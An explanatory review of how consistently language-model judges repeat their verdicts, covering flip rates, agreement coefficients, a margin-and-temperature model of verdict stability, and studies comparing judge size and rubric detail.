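# Do larger language models and more detailed rubrics make repeated verdicts more consistent?

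## What a repeatable verdict is and how it is measured

Language models now grade much of the work that other language models produce, and some of what people write. A developer gives a model (the judge) a piece of work, such as an essay, a summary or a chatbot's answer, along with written criteria (the rubric). The judge returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two responses. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. These judges rank models on public leaderboards, supply training signals for new models and score student essays.

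A verdict that changes when the judge sees the same case again is a poor basis for any of these uses. A larger model or a more detailed rubric might help, but testing either requires a definition of "the same verdict", and studies define it differently. Two studies can correctly report 14% and 24% instability from the same set of runs.

### From rubric to verdict

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context (instructions, criteria, examples, the prompt template) and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. In practice, a program inserts the rubric and the case into a template to make the prompt. For instance, in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), the template instructions were to weigh accuracy, utility and relevance, ignore length and position, and give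 the letter of the best response in double brackets before explaining the choice.

The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how randomly it picks among them; at 0 it always picks the most likely one. An ordinary program called a parser then searches the finished text for the verdict.

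Measured consistency depends partly on how software parses the judge's replies and how researchers count the ones it can't read. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) asked twelve judges for scores in a compact structured format and got a readable answer from every call, though the software had to move off-scale scores to the nearest permitted value. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short answers against ten-item checklists, and 30 of the 210 outputs failed to parse. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for response A. Under a rule like that, failed runs agree with one another, so the judge looks more consistent than it is. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats invalid and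 cut-off replies as a separate category, so a run with no readable verdict disagrees with a run that has one.

Most of the literature uses numeric scores, pairwise choices or pass/fail verdicts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) writes numeric scoring as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q the question and R the response, and pairwise choice as y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Pass/fail has the same inputs as scoring but only two possible outputs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used all three formats: a consistent/inconsistent label for a summary, a rating from 1 to 5, and a choice between two conversations with ties allowed. The format limits how much a verdict can change. For example, if a judge scores the same answer 7 and then 8, the score changes, but with a pass mark of 6 the answer passes both times.

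### Four things called consistency

A run is one complete pass of the judge over a case, with no memory of earlier passes. Test-retest consistency is how far verdicts agree across runs with identical input and settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier call it self-reliability, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, calls it within-judge stability. Paraphrase stability is how far verdicts stay the same when the instructions or rubric are reworded without changing their meaning. Zhu insists on separating the two, because repeated samples at one prompt measure only the noise in generating text. A judge could repeat itself perfectly at temperature 0 and still reverse its verdict when someone replaces "assess" with "evaluate", so a user of a single judge needs to know both its test-retest consistency and its paraphrase stability.

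Authors also use "consistency" to mean that a verdict stays the same when the two compared responses swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) defines the position flip rate as the fraction of cases where the verdict changes after the swap. Repeating the comparison in the same order cannot reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first response has perfect test-retest consistency. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the general point that reliability statistics detect only random error, not steady bias.

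Agreement between different judges is a fourth thing again. Two models can each be perfectly repeatable and disagree on half the cases.

Experiments do not always separate run-to-run noise from the effect of response order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines consistency for a fixed order of responses, but its main experiment randomised the order across the 50 trials per question. Its flip rates for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini therefore include some flips caused by response order as well as run-to-run noise.

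A judge can return the same wrong verdict every time, because repeatability is separate from accuracy and severity. Accuracy is agreement with a reference, such as an objective answer or human labels. Severity is a judge's steady tendency to score higher or lower than a reference.

### Flip rate and repeat agreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of runs on one case that depart from that case's most common verdict. Yagubyan gives the formula:

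flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of runs)

Suppose a judge compares the same two responses 50 times and prefers A in 43 runs and B in 7. The flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14%. The chance that two new runs disagree is higher, at 24%, because either run could be the one that produces B. Two runs agree if both produce A (0.86 × 0.86) or both produce B (0.14 × 0.14), which comes to 76%.

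Exact repeat agreement is the chance that two runs on one case return the same verdict. It equals the sum of the squared verdict shares, which is 76% for an 86/14 split. Some papers instead report unanimity, or how often all runs agree, which falls as the number of runs grows. Here is the same 86/14 case under each measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 1 − 0.86 | 14% |
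| Two runs disagree | 1 − (0.86² + 0.14²) | 24% |
| Exact repeat agreement | 0.86² + 0.14² | 76% |
| Three runs all agree | 0.86³ + 0.14³ | 64% |
| Ten runs all agree | 0.86¹⁰ + 0.14¹⁰ | 22% |

Yagubyan misreads a mean flip rate of about 14% as meaning that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run. If every question had an 86/14 split, about one in four would change, but the splits varied a great deal between questions. Disagreement between two runs is never lower than the flip rate, and equals it only when each question is either perfectly stable or evenly split among the verdicts that occur. The true re-run figure for those two judges is therefore between 14% and roughly 24%.

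The maximum flip rate also depends on the number of possible verdicts. It is 50% with two and rises to two thirds when ties are allowed as a third. One question in Yagubyan's set could therefore reach 56% with GPT-4.1-mini, where the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials.

The term "flip rate" also has no fixed meaning. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which put each of 50 comparisons to Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times, describes its flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that contradict each other. An 8–2 split over ten runs contains 16 contradictory pairs out of 45, or 36%, while Yagubyan's formula gives 20%. Anyone comparing flip rates across papers has to check which calculation each one used.

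### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most cases deserve the same verdict. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, 95% of labels are "consistent" and 5% are "inconsistent". Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

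κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines chance agreement as the sum, over all labels, of the share of cases one rater gives that label times the share the other rater gives it. For test-retest consistency, the two "raters" are two runs of the same judge. Suppose both runs pass 45 of 100 cases, both fail 35, and they disagree on 20, with each run passing ten of those. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each run passes 55% of cases, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and κ is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. In the example with 95% of labels alike and 90% agreement, κ is about −0.05.

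Kappa has the opposite problem when verdicts are almost unanimous. Suppose that, of 100 cases, both runs pass 97, both fail one, and they disagree on two, with each run passing one of them. Agreement is 98% and κ is 0.49. If both runs instead pass the case they both failed, agreement is still 98%, but κ drops to −0.01. If both runs pass every case, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

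Shergadwala (2026) ran into this problem in *The Stability Trap* with judges whose verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, and reported percentage agreement alongside Gwet's AC1. With two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. In the example where κ is −0.01, AC1 is 0.98.

The AC1 and kappa figures are useful for different purposes. In that example, each run failed exactly one case, and the two runs failed different cases. The near-zero kappa matters to someone who uses the judge to catch rare failures, while the 98% figure matters to someone who wants to know how often a re-run would change the record. If a paper gives only one of the two numbers and omits the counts of each label, readers can't tell which situation applies.

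Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of runs and copes with missing verdicts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a judge runs three times on each of four cases and returns pass-pass-pass, pass-pass-pass, fail-fail-fail and pass-pass-fail. In the last case, two of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. The other cases have no disagreement, so the average observed disagreement is 0.667 ÷ 4, or 0.167. The twelve verdicts contain eight passes and four fails, and two drawn at random differ with probability 0.485. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167 ÷ 0.485, or about 0.66, although exact repeat agreement is 83%.

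Alpha also lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. Haldar and Hockenmaier used nominal distance for two-way labels, where every mismatch counts the same, and ordinal distance for 1-to-5 ratings, where confusing a 4 with a 5 counts less than confusing a 1 with a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two runs. Crediting near misses usually raises the coefficient, so ordinal and nominal alphas are not directly comparable, even for the same judge.

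Agreement figures also depend on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found 66% agreement with ties counted as a label, but 82% over the cases where neither judge called a tie. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences on 84.9% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, with a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement of about one third, which they give as the reason for the gap, is too low to explain it, because 84.9% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.77. Their percentage leaves out cases that humans called ties, while kappa presumably includes them, and that difference would account for most of the gap.

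### Coefficients for numeric scores

For numeric scores, researchers often borrow from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that splits the variance of scores by source. The dependability coefficient φ(k) describes how reproducible a score is when the same judge scores each case k times and someone averages the results. Sunkavalli computes it as

φ(k) = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between runs ÷ k)

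Sunkavalli had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese-language practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Pooled over the judges, the variance between essays on the same topic was 13,716 and the variance between runs on the same essay was 1,877. Putting these into the formula gives φ(1) = 13,716 ÷ 15,593, or 0.88, and averaging three runs raises it to 0.96. (Sunkavalli's own coefficients use each judge's separate run-to-run variance, which differs by a factor of about six across the panel.)

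φ(k) is blind to severity. A judge that takes 150 points off every essay on every run scores as well on it as one that takes off none.

φ(1) also depends on how much the essays vary. If the variance among them were a quarter as large, the same judge with the same noise would have a φ(1) of 0.65. Zhu shows the same effect in KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistent the items of a yes/no checklist are with one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A threshold such as "reliability above 0.8" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the cases. The standard deviation across runs is harder to misread. In Sunkavalli's data it is the square root of 1,877, or about 43 points out of 1000.

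An early attempt to put judges on this footing used McDonald's omega. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty took 55 questions, gave the judge five candidate answers to each, and asked for the best one 100 times over, varying only the random seed. Omega assumes that every repetition reflects one underlying "true" judgment plus error:

ω = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ]

Here λᵢ is how strongly repetition i tracks the true judgment, θᵢᵢ is its error variance, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of two repetitions, which the paper treats as zero because the runs are independent. If all repetitions are equally good, omega reduces to φ(k), where k is the number of repetitions. This makes omega easy to overinterpret, because it describes the pooled result of all k runs, while most users of a judge run it once. If single runs correlate at only 0.30 with one another, omega over 100 of them is still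 0.98.

### What "scale" and "rubric detail" refer to

"Larger judge" can mean at least three things. The cleanest measure of size is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. Yang and colleagues compare Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also follow successive releases of one product, MiniMax M2 to M2.7, but warn that this sequence is not a controlled experiment. Other researchers sort judges by price, as Sunkavalli does with cheap, mid and premium tiers.

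These orderings can contradict one another. In the price list that Norman and colleagues compiled in April 2026, GPT-oss 120B cost $0.15 per million input tokens and Qwen 3 8B cost $0.20, though GPT-oss has about fifteen times as many parameters. GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, both cost $2.50. A finding that "bigger" judges repeat themselves more (or less) is therefore unclear unless "bigger" is defined.

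The term "more detailed rubric" is just as vague. A rubric's author can lengthen the definitions of the criteria, describe what a 2 or a 4 looks like, include worked examples, or split one broad judgment into a list of yes/no questions. Shergadwala turned the instructions for a staff-review tool into yes/no questions, such as whether the text stays within 200 words, and excluded 1-to-5 ratings. Sunkavalli compared five separate competency scores with a single overall score, which changes the rubric's structure more than its length.

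Splitting a rubric into separate items also changes how repeatability is measured. If each of ten yes/no items repeats 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten repeat together only 82% of the time. The same checklist therefore looks more stable when measured item by item than as a whole.

A better rubric could reduce differences between judges or differences between one judge's repeated verdicts. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends concrete rubrics because they reduce differences between judges and how much those differences vary from item to item. That reason leaves open whether a more concrete rubric makes one judge more likely to repeat its verdict on the same item.

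## Why a verdict repeats or changes: theory and its predictions

A simple model accounts for much of why some verdicts repeat and others don't. Suppose a judge passes a given piece of work with probability p and fails it otherwise, and its runs are independent. Exact repeat agreement, the sum of the squared verdict shares, is then

repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when p is one half, and it reaches 100% only when p is 0 or 1. In this model, a bigger judge, a lower temperature or a longer rubric can affect test-retest consistency only by changing p.

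### A judge that answers in one token

The probability p is easiest to compute when the judge prints its verdict with no explanation, because it then comes straight from the model's next-token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. A single run shows only one verdict drawn from this distribution, so the output can be "yes" whether p is 51% or 99%.

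The margin expresses the same information as log-odds, m = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) at temperature 1, where p is the probability of the leading verdict. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Temperature divides the margin, so at temperature T

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m/T))

(This is exact if each verdict has only one possible token, and close if one spelling dominates.)

With a margin of 2, the more likely verdict has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1, and repeat agreement is 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.79. At temperature 0.5, the probability rises to 0.98 and agreement to 0.96. With a margin of 0.2, the same drop in temperature raises the probability only from 0.55 to 0.60, and agreement stays close to one half.

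| Margin | Agreement at T = 1 | Agreement at T = 0.5 | Agreement at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 | >0.99 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | >0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 helps most at a margin of about 1.4, where it raises the chance that two verdicts agree by 21 percentage points. It has almost no effect when the margin is close to zero, or when it is so large that the verdict was already stable. At temperature 0, any margin above zero should give perfect repetition, but real verdicts still vary because of numerical effects in the way companies serve models.

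An average flip rate is a poor guide to individual cases if their margins differ widely. Yagubyan found a mean flip rate of 14% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but the verdicts on many of the 29 questions never flipped, while eight questions per judge had flip rates above 20%, some of them close to 50%. A margin of 1.8 on every question would produce the same mean.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* separates how often a judge wavers from how evenly its runs split when it does. In that paper's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself in 5–10% of pairs of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.13–0.24%, a gap of roughly 40 times. But on the cases where a judge wavered at all, 34–40% of the pairs contradicted each other, whichever judge it was. If ten runs on a wavering case were equally likely to split 1–9, 2–8 and so on up to 9–1, the figure would be 41%. So the judges differ mainly in how many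 cases they waver on, and their wavering cases range from mild doubt to a dead heat. (Haiku's figure is shaky, since on one benchmark it wavered on only about 19 cases out of 5,000.)

### When the judge reasons first

The one-token formula fails when a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, as many do. Temperature affects every token of the explanation, and the explanation has usually determined the verdict before the model reaches it.

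In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b checked factual claims against evidence, wrote out its reasoning and then gave one of four verdicts. Across 279 replies, the probability of the printed verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. Taken at face value, these probabilities put the smallest margin at nearly 11 and imply that two runs should disagree less than once in 10,000 cases. Yet 62 of the 279 verdicts (22%) changed when the same model received the same prompts through a different hosting service. The two services may have run the model differently, so some of these changes might not occur in a plain re-run, and the result covers only one model. Still, the verdict token's probability did not indicate how fragile those verdicts were.

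Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the narrowing. They put verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared how spread out the verdict probabilities were with and without a prior explanation. When GPT-4o chose between pairs of responses from MT-Bench, the average standard deviation was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.331 without and 0.186 with. They interpret this as the model committing to one chain of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. Verdicts may still vary between runs, though, because a new run can produce a different chain.

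The formula p² + (1 − p)² still works for a judge that reasons, as long as p covers the whole process:

p = sum over all possible explanations of (probability of the explanation × probability of a pass after it)

This p can't be read from the verdict token, so estimating it takes repeated runs. A lower temperature also no longer necessarily makes the verdict more stable. Suppose a judge can open its explanation in three ways. The most likely opening, with probability 0.4, points out an error and leads to a fail. The other two, with probability 0.3 each, praise different strengths and lead to a pass. At temperature 1, the judge passes the work 60% of the time, and repeat agreement is 0.52. At temperature 0.5, the opening that points out the error becomes more likely, so the pass rate falls to 53% and agreement to 0.50. At temperature 0, the judge always opens with the error and fails the work,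 so agreement is perfect, but the verdict is the one it gave only 40% of the time at temperature 1.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps or hurts consistency is mixed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 under eight sets of instructions. On an unchanged re-run, 17.7–21.2% of outcomes changed under the four sets that asked for reasoning first, compared with 2.0–7.0% under the four that asked for only a label. The comparison isn't clean, because the label-only prompts could also drop other instructions. They also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% under the benchmark's standard criteria, and a judge that keeps calling ties will look stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the opposite effect for weaker models. Without an explanation, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on hard comparisons by that paper's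 measures, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly. Presumably, an explanation can add randomness but also widen the margin by working out which response is better.

### Do verdicts change mainly on close calls?

If the model is right, verdicts should change mostly in cases with small margins. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the clearest data on this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They ran it five times on 819 pairs, each a student's chemistry answer and one grading criterion, and on 59 pairs from HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions. They posed the question in three formats.

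In one format, 2.9% of the chemistry pairs changed verdict at least once, and in another, 3.3% did. In all three formats, every pair that changed verdict had a mean probability of passing within 0.1 of 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of at most about 0.4. The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts did. Depending on the format, only 4–36% of the chemistry pairs got exactly the same probability in all five runs.

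This result supports the idea of a margin but doesn't test random sampling, because Jev doesn't draw its verdict at random. In the simplest format, any probability of at least one half counts as a pass. If Jev did draw at random, the verdict on a pair with a 0.9 chance of passing would have a 41% chance of changing at least once in five runs, and there would have been changes well outside the narrow band. Rao and Callison-Burch observed something closer to a temperature-0 judge with a little noise in its probabilities, where the noise matters only near the threshold. The informative finding is that the noise was small. Given small noise, it follows arithmetically that a verdict can flip only if its mean probability is near one half, because a flip requires probabilities on both sides of one half.

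Some other decision models are noisier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent 972 comparisons twice to each of eight decision models, including Jev. Between the two runs, the probability changed by 0.003 on average for the typical model but by about 0.10 for Solar Decide. On the harder of the two sets of comparisons, Solar changed nearly one verdict in ten, while six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of theirs. Whether a margin is wide enough to make a verdict likely to repeat therefore depends on how noisy the particular judge is.

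Lukassen and colleagues also added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. Pooled across most of their tests, the cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Two kinds of cue, an emotional tone and a fake citation on the better answer, also flipped confident verdicts. A wide margin protects a verdict against noise, but a change in the input can move the margin itself.

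Yorke offers the closest test for a judge that writes text. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics questions. It scored each pair in both orders on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Yorke averaged the scores from the two orders, took the average's distance from a tie in one run as the margin, and counted how often the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed between two other runs.

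| Distance from a tie in a separate run | Outcomes that changed on a re-run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

The pattern fits the model, with some reservations. Some of the slope comes from the scoring, since a half-point move can turn a tie into a win but not reverse a strong preference. The rate also stops falling at around 5%, so a strong preference in one run is not guaranteed to be stable. Finally, this margin comes from the labels the judge printed, so it only roughly approximates log-odds.

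Rao and Callison-Burch also judged 82 pairs twice with GPT-5.6 Luna, a text-writing judge whose provider fixes the temperature at 1. It returned the same verdict both times on 71 pairs (87%). They didn't collect its probabilities, so we can't tell whether the other 11 were close calls.

### What the model predicts for size, temperature and rubric detail

Lowering the temperature should improve a one-token judge's consistency most on cases with moderate margins. For a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, consistency might improve unevenly until the temperature is close to 0.

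The model gives no general reason to expect larger judges to be more consistent. A larger judge that spots a decisive error will have a wider margin than a smaller judge that misses it. But a larger judge may also notice that two responses have different strengths, where a smaller one prefers the longer response every time. In that case the better judge has the narrower margin. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Haiku is the smaller and cheaper model. One pair of models can't establish a general trend, but it does show that moving up a product range doesn't always make verdicts more repeatable.

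A more detailed rubric should make verdicts more consistent when it settles cases that the old wording left open. For example, a new rule that an answer must cite a source makes the verdict clearer for an answer that cites nothing, and perhaps for one with a full reference. But it may turn a previously clear case into a close call if the answer names a book without the author or page. Extra score levels also add boundaries where repeated scores can differ. The effect of a longer rubric therefore depends on where its boundaries fall among the actual cases, and length alone predicts very little.

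Greater consistency does not make the favoured verdict right. If a one-token judge favours the wrong verdict with a margin of 2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its repeat agreement from 0.79 to 0.96 but cuts its chance of being right from 12% to 2%. Across a set of cases with margins of 2, where the favoured verdict matches the reference 70% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 65% to 69%. Neither a lower temperature nor a majority vote over many runs can raise accuracy above 70%. Among the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, Kev 4B repeated 100% of its verdicts on the harder set and agreed with the preference labels on 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

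### Reliability as a ceiling on validity

Psychologists worked out a general form of this argument for human tests more than a century ago. Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus random error. The "true score" is the average that the same work would get over endless repetitions under the same conditions. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, and it equals the correlation between two independent runs. If the errors are random, the correlation between the scores and an outside criterion, such as expert marks, is

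r(scores, criterion) = r(true scores, criterion) × √reliability

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the scores' correlation with any criterion can't exceed the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the maximum correlation is 0.80.

For most judges that score on a numeric scale, this ceiling is probably not the main problem. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, a single run had a reliability of about 0.88, which allows a correlation of up to 0.94. Suppose the judges' true scores correlated at 0.5 with expert marks. A single run would then correlate at 0.47, and an average of three runs at 0.49. Most of the gap from a perfect correlation would remain, because the judges consistently reward something other than what the experts reward.

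Pass/fail verdicts have a similar ceiling. If R is the average repeat agreement of independent runs, accuracy against a fixed reference can be at most

(1 + √(2R − 1)) ÷ 2

A judge with a repeat agreement of 0.79 can't be more than 88% accurate, and it could be as little as 12% accurate if it favours the wrong verdict on every item. Low reliability therefore proves that a judge has a problem, but a highly reliable judge may still be wrong most of the time.

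The term "true score" makes this easy to forget, because it refers to the judge's own long-run average, including any steady bias. A judge that scored essays purely by word count would have a reliability of 1. The effect of the prompt's wording is also part of the true score, because it is the same in every run. In a pilot by Zhu, the judge gave each of 20 answers the same score in two runs, which makes the reliability coefficient 1.000 regardless of how accurate the scores were.

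### Three statistics that can mislead

Repeated runs cost money, and reference labels cost more. Several statistics from test theory need only one pass over a set of answers and no reference labels. Zhu argues that three of these statistics can mislead people who apply them to language model judges.

In Zhu's test case, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers using ten-item checklists and produced 180 readable outputs. A program assembled each answer from known statements, so the correct verdict on every item is certain. Zhu computed each statistic on the judge's verdicts and again on the correct verdicts, which a perfect judge would give. If a perfect judge also gets a poor value, that value can't be evidence against the real judge.

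KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The 0.52 describes the answers and the checklist, not the judge's reliability. Zhu concedes that so close a match is partly luck, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.07. Random errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered on certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The argument doesn't depend on the match, because the formula for KR-20 contains no term for the judge. In Zhu's simulations, two sets of answers had almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) although the simulated judge made twice as many errors on one as on the other. This objection is the strongest of Zhu's three, and it would hold for any judge.

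The other two statistics concern pass marks. Here they are beside the judge's actual accuracy, with "perfect" meaning the value for the correct verdicts.

| Pass mark (of 10) | Judge's accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), perfect | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
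| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The dependability index Φ(λ) describes how far scores lie from the pass mark λ, relative to error. Leaving out a small correction, it is

Φ(λ) = (variance between answers + (mean − λ)²) ÷ (variance between answers + (mean − λ)² + error variance)

Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances, not the probability of a correct decision, although it also runs from 0 to 1. Its error variance includes variation from which items happen to be on the checklist, so even perfect verdicts fall short of 1. The index also rises as the pass mark moves away from the average score. With the spread of scores in Zhu's data, a perfect judge would get 0.54 at a pass mark of five and about 0.87 at nine, though it makes no mistakes at either. Zhu is clearly right that nobody should read Φ(λ) as accuracy, but it is less clear whether many people do. Zhu looked at the four most closely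 related papers on judges and found none that made any of the three mistakes in exactly this form, although one treated a reliability below 0.7 as proof that a model can't judge.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy is harder to dismiss. It treats the ten items as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result the answer would get on the whole pool. An exam board that writes new questions every year needs that estimate, but a developer with a fixed checklist only needs to know whether the judge applied those ten items correctly. The objection is therefore to using the statistic for the wrong purpose. The size of the mismatch is also specific to Zhu's data, where there are only ten items and they correlate weakly (0.10 on average). With a longer checklist, the perfect judge's value would move towards 1.

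Its companion, decision consistency, is the easiest to confuse with test-retest consistency, because both use p² + (1 − p)². For decision consistency, p is the chance that an answer passes on a fresh set of checklist items, not on a fresh run of the judge. At a pass mark of five, decision consistency is 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so about a quarter of the verdicts would be expected to change with a fresh set of items. Zhu scored these answers only once, so the data can't show how many would change on a re-run.

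Zhu proposes either collecting reference labels or rewording the scoring instruction several times and measuring how much the scores change. In a simulation of a judge that repeats itself perfectly, with 210 answers and three wordings, the method's estimates of the effect of wording were correct on average. But three wordings are too few for a reliable estimate from a single study. The estimate of the simulated judge's dependability should have been about 0.87, but it ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of simulated studies.

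## Repeated runs compared across larger and smaller judges

Theory gives no general reason to expect larger judges to be more consistent, so the question needs experiments. An ideal experiment would train and serve several sizes of the same model in the same way, then have each judge identical cases many times. The published studies all fall short of this. Some rerun identical cases but compare models that differ in much more than size. Others compare sizes within one family but swap the order of the two responses between passes. A swap test counts a steady preference for the first response as inconsistency and can't separate that preference from ordinary run-to-run noise.

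### Seventeen judges at temperature 0

The largest set of identical reruns comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 17 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where the reference is objective correctness. They ran seven judges five times on each pair and the other ten, mostly newer ones, three times. They set the temperature to 0 and turned off caching so that no judge could return a stored reply.

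They also tried to keep the judges from reasoning before the verdict, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens to reason, and GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7 had no restriction.

| Judge | Released | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
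| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.955 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
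| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Mean of all 17 | | 0.944 | 0.913 |

The values that Norman and colleagues label Krippendorff's alpha match the share of run pairs that agree exactly. On MT-Bench, 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs departed from its majority verdict. When one run out of three dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, so 4.2% of pairs disagree and 95.8% agree, which is the value in the table. Alpha would divide the 4.2% by the disagreement expected from chance and subtract the result from 1. With three possible verdicts, chance disagreement can't exceed two thirds, so alpha would be at most 0.94. The other judges' figures fit the same reading, so the 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B means that two runs returned the same verdict 99.2% of the time.

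Qwen 3 8B is the smallest judge with a published size, and it came first on both sets, though it was also among the least accurate and strongly favoured one position. Its 0.001 lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench is meaningless, because with only 350 cases a value near 0.90 is uncertain by about 0.025 in either direction. On MT-Bench the uncertainty is below 0.01, so its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably real.

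Three of the judges have their parameter counts in their names. On MT-Bench, their agreement falls as size rises, from 0.992 at 8 billion parameters to 0.954 at 70 billion and 0.947 at 120 billion. On JudgeBench, the 120-billion model has higher agreement than the 70-billion one. Three models from three companies can't establish a downward trend, but their results are some evidence against an upward one.

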